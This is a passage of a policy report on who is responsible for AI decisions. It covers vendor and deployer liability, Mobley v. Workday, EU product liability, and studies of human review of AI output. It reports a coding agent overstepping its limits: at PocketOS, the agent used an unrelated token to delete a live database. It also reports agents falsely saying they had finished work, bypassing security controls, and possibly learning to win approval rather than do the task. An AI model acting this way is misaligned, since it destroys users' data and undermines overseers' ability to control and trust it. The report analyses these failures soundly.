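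Shariff proposes scoring the gap between documents and practice through a similar comparison of decision records, along with interviews and a study of who influences whom. He has not yet tested the method, and the insurer would probably find a list of the differences more useful than a score.

Some discretion can't be written as a rule. For example, the clerk may have approved 800 euros for a customer who had just lost her job and needed a phone to find work. The model should pass such a case to someone authorised to make an exception. Shariff also argues that agents shift power towards whoever sets their goals and permissions. An engineer who raises the model's limit from 500 euros to 5,000 alters more decisions in a day than a clerk makes in a week, so the head of claims should have to approve the change. IMDA recommends a full governance review when an organisation updates the model or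 adjusts its autonomy.

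## The view that developers and vendors share responsibility

The insurer's head of claims can approve every change her own engineers make, but the vendor may change the model without asking her. A 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers let the company update its services periodically, and required it to notify customers only if an update materially reduced what the services could do. An update that made a model slightly stricter about water damage might not require notice, and the insurer would then learn of it from complaints.

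Supporters of shared responsibility point out that a deployer usually can't see the training data, retrain the model or correct a fault inside it, while the developer can. If duties depend on control, the developer has some of them, and so does the vendor that built a product on the model.

Sharing responsibility also gives vendors more reason to fix faults. Suppose a vendor sells one claims model to 50 insurers, and the model misreads a policy clause. The fault costs each insurer 20,000 euros a year, or a million in total, and the vendor could fix it for 200,000. The repair is worth making, but if only the insurers bear the loss, the vendor saves nothing by making it, and no single insurer would spend 200,000 euros to save 20,000 a year. Competition helps a little, since insurers can move to a rival, but they have to notice the fault first, and each sees only its own files.

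### Many hands and disclaimers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to holding anyone accountable for harm caused by software. Many people contribute to a system, so no one person seems to have caused the harm. Programmers regard bugs as inevitable, and therefore as nobody's fault. People blame the computer. Companies claim ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

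Bovens's problem of many hands, discussed earlier, arises inside a single organisation. With software, the people involved also work for different companies, and each company can blame the others.

One of Nissenbaum's cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing some of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), found that the manufacturer had removed the hardware safety locks used on earlier models and relied on software instead. Operators saw cryptic error messages such as "Malfunction 54". At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the physicist and the operator found they could reproduce the malfunction by editing the treatment data quickly. They had found a fault that the manufacturer missed, but users still depended on the manufacturer to repair the code in every machine.

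Nissenbaum recommended clear standards of care for software and strict liability for defective consumer software. She explains how accountability gets lost but not how often, and she doesn't settle how to divide a loss when both the maker and the user were careless.

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test of this view is Derek Mobley's 2023 lawsuit against Workday over its hiring software. Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has disabilities, said the software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times when he applied to companies that used it, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. His surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

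Mobley doesn't allege that Workday was his employer, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) points out. But the federal discrimination laws he relies on also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent because employers had allegedly given it work their own staff would traditionally do, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. She contrasted this with software such as a spreadsheet, which only applies the employer's criteria. Mobley had received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no human had made the decision. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

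Agency law fits Workday better than it fits software, because a company can consent to act for someone else. Lin's test also depends on what the vendor does, regardless of how its contracts describe its role. Under that test, plaintiffs can sue the vendor without releasing the employers.

On 16 May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a nationwide collective action on the age claim, open to rejected applicants aged 40 and over who choose to join (Holland & Knight, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* explains that certification let Mobley notify other applicants, and that Workday could contest it after the two sides had exchanged evidence. It also notes that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the disparate-impact theory. That leaves more of the enforcement to private lawsuits like this one.

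In January 2026, Workday argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants against disparate impact, a reading that two appeals courts share, according to HR Dive. Judge Lin refused to dismiss the claim. In June she also let claims under Californian law proceed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and operates its screening tools from its headquarters in the state (Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workday had objected that it made no sense to apply Californian law to a Texan seeking work in Texas with a Texan employer. The ruling bases the choice of law on where the vendor controls the tool, which is close to the principle that duties follow control.

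The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes that could include millions of people. On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said two companies had built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

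Those facts may well defeat a class action, which requires the members' claims to have enough in common. They also illustrate Nissenbaum's point, because a rejected applicant can't tell which feature scored her, who built it or how the employer had set it up. The case establishes that a vendor can be sued on this theory, but no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

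### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers of defective products strictly liable for certain harms. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether supplied on a device or through the cloud, so an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

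Several rules tie a manufacturer's duties to its control over the product. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply a necessary security update. If a vendor builds a faulty model into its own product, the injured person can sue the vendor and generally the model's developer too. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself, so an insurer that retrained a model on its own files might become one.

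Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except to the product itself or to property used only for professional purposes |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless used for professional purposes |
| Purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy | Not by itself |

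A patient injured because a hospital's software recommended the wrong dose could therefore claim compensation from the developer, but a woman wrongly refused a loan by a model could not.

The patient must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes the steps that depend on technical evidence easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer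 can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules address the complaint that outsiders can't inspect a model, but mainly in cases of physical harm. Most of the decisions in this report concern money, work or benefits, and people who lose these have to rely on laws other than the directive.

### What the withdrawn proposal would have added

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission put forward in September 2022, would have filled part of that gap. It would have applied to fault-based claims against deployers as well as developers, and covered any kind of damage that national law recognises, including financial loss and discrimination. Companies could also have brought claims under it.

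If a lender had ignored its duties under the AI Act and its model had refused a qualified applicant, the proposal would have required her to show that the lender was at fault, that the fault probably influenced the output, and that the output caused her loss. The court would then have presumed that the fault led to the output, the step an outsider is least able to prove. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presumed a breach of duty if a company refused.

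The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The proposal would have helped applicants refused a loan or a job to obtain evidence and prove their claims. It would not have given them a new right to compensation, because it created no new duty and they would still have had to establish fault. Claimants who can't see the model, the data or the settings need that help most. They now depend on national rules of proof, which differ between countries, and on older laws such as the GDPR, which allows compensation for harm caused by a violation.

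### An American bill on hacking

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Act was still a bill when the law firm Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November.

MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a bill that would extend the main federal hacking statute to AI agents and divide responsibility between operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either party.

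Hawley told a Senate hearing that companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to training their agents if they expected to be liable for what the agents did (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). He calls agents products, and Ferguson, the FTC's chair, similarly compares them to tools.

The proposed division is sensible because each party answers for something it can know. The developer can test whether its agent can break into a server, and the operator knows where it has sent the agent. It is less clear whose recklessness counts. In MeriTalk's summary it seems to be the agent's, but an agent has no state of mind for a court to examine. Hawley has also written of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", and a test based on the user's recklessness would be easier to apply.

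The bill would not help someone whose claim, loan or job application a model wrongly refused, because a refusal isn't hacking. The AI LEAD Act, a separate bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would go further by classifying AI systems as products and allowing product liability claims when they cause harm (Senator Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

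### Contracts that leave the customer "solely responsible"

Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) observes that legislators are trying to place more responsibility on developers, while developers' contracts place it on their customers. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement, the customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking that they are accurate and appropriate. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* suggested doing this with human review "as appropriate". OpenAI replaced the 2025 version on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such terms.

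Meta adopted similar language for business users, effective 30 October 2026. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes a clause under which customers "assume any and all risks" of its AI features. Businesses accept the terms by continuing to use Meta's products and cannot negotiate them. The article's objection is that the customer bears the consequences despite having the least insight into how the model behaves.

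OpenAI's 2025 agreement also capped each side's liability to the other at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. Suppose the insurer pays 60,000 euros a year under such terms, and a fault makes the model pay 2,000 invalid claims averaging 180 euros. The insurer loses 360,000 euros and can recover at most 60,000. It may recover nothing, because OpenAI promised only that the service would broadly match its documentation and otherwise supplied it "as is".

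Two businesses can generally divide a loss in this way, because both agreed to it and the price can reflect the risk. But a contract binds only the parties to it. If the insurer's system sends a claimant's medical file to a stranger, an agreement making the insurer solely responsible doesn't bind the claimant. Any duty the developer owes her comes from legislation or from the general law on causing harm, and the developer can't cancel it through a contract with the insurer.

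New York's highest court decided a similar point for cars in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). Donald MacPherson was injured when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer. The court held that Buick owed him a duty of care even though it had no contract with him. The Product Liability Directive goes further and bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person.

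That protection is limited because, in many legal systems, negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss caused by a stranger. A claimant wrongly refused 180 euros can therefore usually sue only the insurer.

Contracts can also determine who pays in the end. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer had to cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sued over an application the customer had built, and the cap didn't apply to that promise. (OpenAI made its own uncapped promise to cover claims that its services infringed intellectual property.) So if the claimant won 50,000 euros from the developer, the developer could pass the bill to the insurer and would bear the loss only if the insurer couldn't pay. This weakens the incentive developer liability is supposed to create. A legislature that wants developers to fix their models should restrict such promises where only the developer could correct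 the fault that caused the harm.

### What only the deployer decides

Defenders of the deployer-first rule reply that a model does no harm until somebody gives it a task. The insurer chose to let a model settle claims, decided which files it could access and set the limit at 500 euros. Another company could use the same model to draft newsletters. Workday makes a version of this argument when it says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes that at least some employers can switch the AI features on or off.

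If developers had to answer for every use, they would have to investigate their customers or refuse risky ones, and hospitals and small insurers might lose access to useful tools. Shared responsibility can also worsen the problem of many hands that Nissenbaum describes. A claimant who faces three companies, each blaming the other two, may be worse off than one who only has to sue the insurer.

This reply is persuasive for a general-purpose model but much less so for a product sold to do one job. A company that markets software for screening applicants has chosen the task, just as its customer has. Developers also sometimes restrict how customers deploy their models. From 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy requires human oversight of high-impact decisions that affect people's rights and wellbeing, according to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026). A developer that can set such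 a condition, and withdraw its model from a customer who ignores it, has some control over how businesses use the model.

The risk of confusing the claimant is a reason to let her recover the full amount from the deployer, but it doesn't excuse the vendor or developer. The insurer could pay her and then seek a share from either of them. To divide the loss, a court could look at whether other customers had the same problem. If all 50 insurers see the same clause misread despite using different limits and data, the fault is probably in the model, but if only one does, its own settings are the more likely cause. The vendor is usually the only party that hears from all 50, so it should have to record their reports, look for patterns and warn the other insurers.

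## Does human review catch errors?

Many of the duties described so far depend on a reviewer noticing when a model is wrong. They include Colorado's right to human review, the approvals that IMDA recommends before irreversible steps, and the contract terms that tell customers to check a model's output. If reviewers rarely catch errors, the view that a person must decide is weakened most. An organisation could satisfy a rule requiring human involvement by paying someone to click "accept", and the people affected would be no safer. The argument from mercy would still hold, and it would still be useful to have an official whom others can question, but neither prevents mistakes.

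Reviewers can also make things worse by overturning recommendations that were right, so a fair test has to count both kinds of mistake.

### Hiring and lending

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people choose job candidates with and without recommendations from a simulated AI system. For each job, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. The researchers used work histories that other people had rated as similarly good, and signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural groups. Some simulated systems recommended White and non-White candidates equally, and others favoured one group.

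Participants who saw no recommendations, or balanced ones, chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. Those who saw recommendations favouring one group favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. Previous hiring experience made no difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

No real jobs were at stake, which may have made participants less careful. But the design also shows why even a careful recruiter could miss the bias. The candidates were about equally qualified, so no single recommendation was clearly wrong, and the bias appeared only across many choices. A recruiter who checks one application at a time has little to notice. To find this kind of bias, an employer has to compare results across groups of applicants. Yet most employers rely on human reviewers. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which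 only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each professional chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

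About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Those deciding alone slightly favoured women. With the generic model they favoured men, and with the fair model the gender gap disappeared. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

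These professionals often disagreed with the software. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Whichever model they had, most would have earned significantly more by always following it. Their disagreements didn't cancel out the model's discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias.

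This result is a problem for any organisation that cites its override rate as evidence of real human control. If the insurer's reviewers overturned a fifth of the model's recommendations, that would show that they felt free to disagree, but not that they overturned the right ones. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

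Earlier research supports this. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person to a good model, or giving a model to a skilled person, can therefore make decisions worse. The person may still contribute something, since a recruiter with a model can do better than the recruiter would alone and still do worse than the model.

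### Doctors given wrong advice

A medical image usually has a correct reading, so researchers can count how often doctors resist a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

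| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so an employer looking only at those cases would see no reason to pay for experience. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

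The experiment can't establish how often radiologists miss errors at work. Three wrong suggestions in ten is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product. If errors were rarer, doctors might catch an even smaller share of them, because each would follow a longer run of good suggestions.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. People often defend human review as a second opinion, but a second opinion is most useful when the reviewer hasn't already seen the model's advice.

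The same review reports that junior doctors and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output, though they may also benefit most from the software. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians received lists of possible diagnoses of rare blood diseases from language models. The lists helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists removed much of the benefit. This creates a staffing problem, because an organisation saves most by pairing a model with junior staff, who are least able to tell when its output is wrong.

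### When reviewers succeed

Review worked better in a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in 6.5% of the model's responses. A cardiologist overseeing the model usually identified the hallucinations, and the two together made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out any hallucinations they missed.

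A doctor with the patient's file open could check some of these errors in seconds, such as when the model assumed the patient's sex or described a feature of a heart scan that the scan's report didn't mention. The model often corrected its answer when a cardiologist questioned it. A radiologist given a wrong suggestion about a mammogram has nothing comparable to look up, so she must trust her own reading of the image over the software's.

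The best-known example outside medicine of human review catching errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A model gives each case a risk score. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that screeners overrode the wrong scores more often than the others.

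This evidence comes from decisions about real families, which makes it more persuasive than another laboratory test, although it concerns one county and one fault. It probably helped that the screeners had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them, that they had experience of similar cases, and that they were free to disagree. A reviewer at the insurer who sees only a claim summary written by the same model that recommends refusal has no other information to check it against, so any mistake in the summary will make the refusal look right.

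Practice alone doesn't seem to teach people to catch an algorithm's errors. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers describe their own experiment. Neither using the algorithm over several rounds nor receiving an explanation of how it worked taught people to disregard its poor recommendations.

These results suggest that catching errors depends more on what the reviewer can check than on the subject. Cardiologists could compare the model's statements with the patient's records, and call screeners could compare the score with the call. People did worst when they had little besides their own judgement to weigh against the recommendation, or when the fault was a pattern visible only across several files.

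### Approving what an agent does

A person who uses a coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of small steps a day, such as running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve them unread. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a common type of command.

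Better evidence comes from a controlled test in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers became less vigilant as they handled more requests. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

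An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that it allowed, so using both layers would have stopped 943 commands. The insurer's managers therefore have reason to doubt that two layers of checking are always much safer than one.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for many customers. The testers were also working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for these factors to explain easily. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

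Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, such as a preference for another design, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors people catch. But the gap suggests that people engage more with one substantial question than with each of a long series of small ones.

The most serious failures may also be the hardest to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user hadn't expected. They found 4,367 posts describing such failures and sorted them into 23 types. In one case, an agent reported that it had finished when it had left one of 15 files unchanged, and the user discovered this only later.

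The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate some of the failures. Users tended to rate the types they considered more severe, such as bypassing a security control or taking a consequential step without asking, as harder to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, and they judged how noticeable a failure would be rather than trying to detect one. Surveys like this probably also understate hidden failures, because a user who never noticed that an agent had bypassed a control will report that it never happened.

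*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem gets worse with time because overseeing an agent erodes the skills that oversight needs. The paper builds on the work of the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called this loss of practice an irony of automation. Elish saw the same loss in the pilots of flight 447. A claims reviewer who hasn't assessed a claim from scratch for two years may no longer recognise an unusual one.

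Mitchell and colleagues add a worry specific to systems that learn from human feedback. If a developer treats approvals as evidence of good performance, training may reward whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified, easily skimmed plans. The agent could then become better at getting approval without becoming better at its task. They present this as a possible feedback loop and haven't measured it. Theirs is a position paper, and some of the evidence on lost skills is self-reported by users, so a decline in skills is plausible but its speed is unknown.

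One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise an action partway through a plan they may not have followed. The drop from 17% to 5% within a single session partly supports this reply, since the testers became less careful as they got used to the requests.

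### When review does more harm than good

If the insurer's reviewers spend two of their eight working hours on breaks, phone calls and meetings, the time they have for each of their 600 files falls from 96 seconds to 72.

Suppose 30 of the 600 recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch half of them. At that speed they also misread some files and overturn 3% of the 570 correct recommendations, which is about 17. The insurer ends up with about 32 wrong decisions, 15 from the model and 17 from the two reviewers it pays. Without review, there would have been 30.

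To break even, the reviewers have to remove as many errors as they add. They add 17.1 on average, so they need to catch 17.1 of the 30, or 57%. In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *f* is the share of right ones that reviewers overturn, then

break-even catch rate = *f* × (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

With *e* at 5% and *f* at 3%, this gives 0.03 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 57%.

The formula implies that review of a very accurate model is worthwhile only if the reviewers rarely overturn a right answer, so the same review process can become harmful as models improve. Suppose a new version of the model gets only 12 of the 600 wrong, and the reviewers still overturn 3% of the other 588. They would add about 18 errors, so even if they caught all 12 of the model's mistakes, the decisions would be worse than with no review.

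Reducing mistaken overrides can therefore help more than catching extra errors. If a colleague had to confirm each override and this cut the mistaken ones from 3% to 1%, reviewers would add about six errors instead of 17. The break-even catch rate for the original model would fall from 57% to 19%. Requiring confirmation might also discourage reviewers from overturning real errors, so the insurer would have to measure both the catch rate and the rate of mistaken overrides after the change.

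The insurer's rates can't be taken from the experiments. In the test of dangerous commands, people caught 13.6% of them, far below 57%, but the vendor did not report how often they refused safe commands. A reviewer who accepts everything neither adds nor removes errors. Her work doesn't harm claimants directly, but it lets the insurer advertise a safeguard it doesn't have.

An error count also gives every error the same weight. A wrong refusal may leave someone without money for a phone she needs for work, while a wrong payment of 180 euros costs the insurer 180 euros. If the reviewers mostly catch wrong refusals, and their own errors are mostly wrong payments, claimants may be better off with 32 errors than with 30. An insurer that wants to defend its reviewers on this ground should count the two types of error separately.

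It is better to send reviewers only the files where errors are common and serious. As before, suppose 120 of the 600 recommendations are refusals, and that half of the 30 errors are among them. Reviewers who overturn 3% of the 105 correct refusals add about three errors, so they break even if they catch 21% of the 15 wrong ones. Even if they still caught only half, the day's errors would fall from 30 to about 26, and they would probably do better because they would have six minutes per file instead of 72 seconds. The other 480 recommendations would take effect without review. The 15 errors among them would mostly be payments that the insurer shouldn't have made, and it can choose to accept that cost.

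### Designs that may help

Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to support reviewers, some with more evidence behind them than others. One is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. The studies of doctors give good reason to try this, because wrong advice made people perform worse than they did alone. But reviewers would have to do the whole task by hand, so it would suit the insurer's 120 refusals better than all 600 files. It also gives reviewers regular practice at assessing claims, which should slow any loss of skill.

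Asking for approval less often also looks promising. The test of dangerous commands suggests that people lose vigilance within a session, which supports regular breaks, rotation between tasks and shorter review shifts. An agent could also submit finished work for approval instead of interrupting at every step, provided that every step can be reversed. Anthropic's figures on rejected plans are consistent with this, though nobody has shown that people catch more errors that way. Software could handle checks that don't need judgement, such as whether a payment exceeds its limit, and leave the rest to people. Tomašev and colleagues would have agents deliberately interrupt when a request is permitted but ambiguous in its context, so that reviewers focus on cases a rule can't decide.

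According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong output. If a model gives a fluent reason for refusing a claim for a damaged phone, the reviewer may find the refusal harder to question. It would probably help more if the reviewer could check the photograph of the phone and the policy clause more quickly than they could read the model's summary.

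Reviewers may also need to learn how their decisions turned out. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Only 13 people took part, but their answers suggest that training reviewers to be fair won't achieve much if the organisation rewards something else. The insurer could show its reviewers which of their decisions it later reversed on appeal.

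For discrimination, the best results came from changing the model. Wilson and colleagues found that people who first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status became 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. That gain was useful but small compared with the effect of the biased recommendations. In the European experiment, professionals who received advice from the fair model showed no gender gap. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson's co-author Aylin Caliskan says she doesn't want to place all the responsibility on the people using AI, because the scientists who build these systems know the risks and need to reduce the bias.

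An organisation can test its own reviewers by planting errors. The insurer could slip five wrong recommendations a day into the files, without telling the reviewers which ones, and withdraw them before they took effect. After 20 working days it would have 100 results. If the reviewers had caught 50 of them, their true catch rate would probably lie between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to show that they might be below 57%. A senior colleague would also have to recheck a sample of the reviewers' overrides to estimate how many correct recommendations they overturn.

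The planted errors would need to resemble the model's real ones, including the subtle ones, or the test would overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers who fear for their jobs may overturn anything that looks slightly odd, which would raise both their catch rate and their number of mistaken overrides. The insurer should therefore look for faults in the process before it blames a reviewer for a low catch rate.

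## Can an organisation know what its system can reach and how it fails?

If reviewers miss many of a system's errors, an organisation has to rely more on the limits it sets beforehand. People who put control first assume that an organisation can map what its system can read and change, and foresee the system's failures well enough to guard against them. If that assumption is wrong, no organisation can fulfil a duty of control, and there is a stronger case for holding the organisation responsible for its system's acts regardless of what it knew, or for placing more of the duty on developers, who may know more.

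Incidents at a small software company, at Amazon and at OpenAI suggest that an organisation can find out most of what its system can reach if it looks, but can only estimate how the system will behave in situations nobody has tried.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

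The agent ran into a mismatch in its login details. It searched for an access token, or digital key, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, apparently to clear the mismatch. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation. The volume held both the live database and its ordinary backups, so Crane was left with a copy that was three months old.

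On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway had kept separate disaster backups off-site.

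A different control could have stopped the damage at each step:

| What happened | What would have prevented it | Who could have done it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to fix the login problem itself | A block on changes outside its task, so that it had to stop and ask | PocketOS or Cursor |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping keys where the agent can't read them | PocketOS |
| The token worked across the whole account | A token limited to the job it was for | PocketOS, if Railway offered one |
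| Railway deleted the volume immediately | A delay, or confirmation through a separate channel | Railway |
| The ordinary backups disappeared too | A recent copy stored elsewhere that PocketOS could restore | PocketOS or Railway |
| Nobody knew for over a day whether the data had survived | A rehearsed recovery | PocketOS and Railway |

Crane blames Cursor for marketing safeguards that failed, and Railway for the design of its service. He says every Railway token is in effect all-powerful, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens limited to one workspace or project already existed. He concedes that customers couldn't easily tell which type to choose, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. Crane may still have a point,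 because limiting a token to one project doesn't limit what it can do there. A token for managing a live project's domains might also have been able to delete that project's data.

Abdelwahab also admits that Railway's website let customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, while the older command that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" to which the customer had given a token with full permissions. Tom's Hardware could find no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026).

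Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, observes that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. Those rules may have been weaker than Crane suggests. When he asked the agent for an explanation, its reply quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the software programmers use to track versions of their code, but deleting a volume at a hosting company isn't a git command. The writer of such a rule has to anticipate the forbidden act, whereas removing the token would have prevented acts nobody anticipated.

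PocketOS could have learned almost everything it needed to know before 24 April. A search of the files would have found the token, and Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It was harder to discover what the token could do, and Crane says he would never have stored it had he known, but he could have tested it on an empty volume. None of these checks required predicting that an agent would respond to a login problem by deleting a database.

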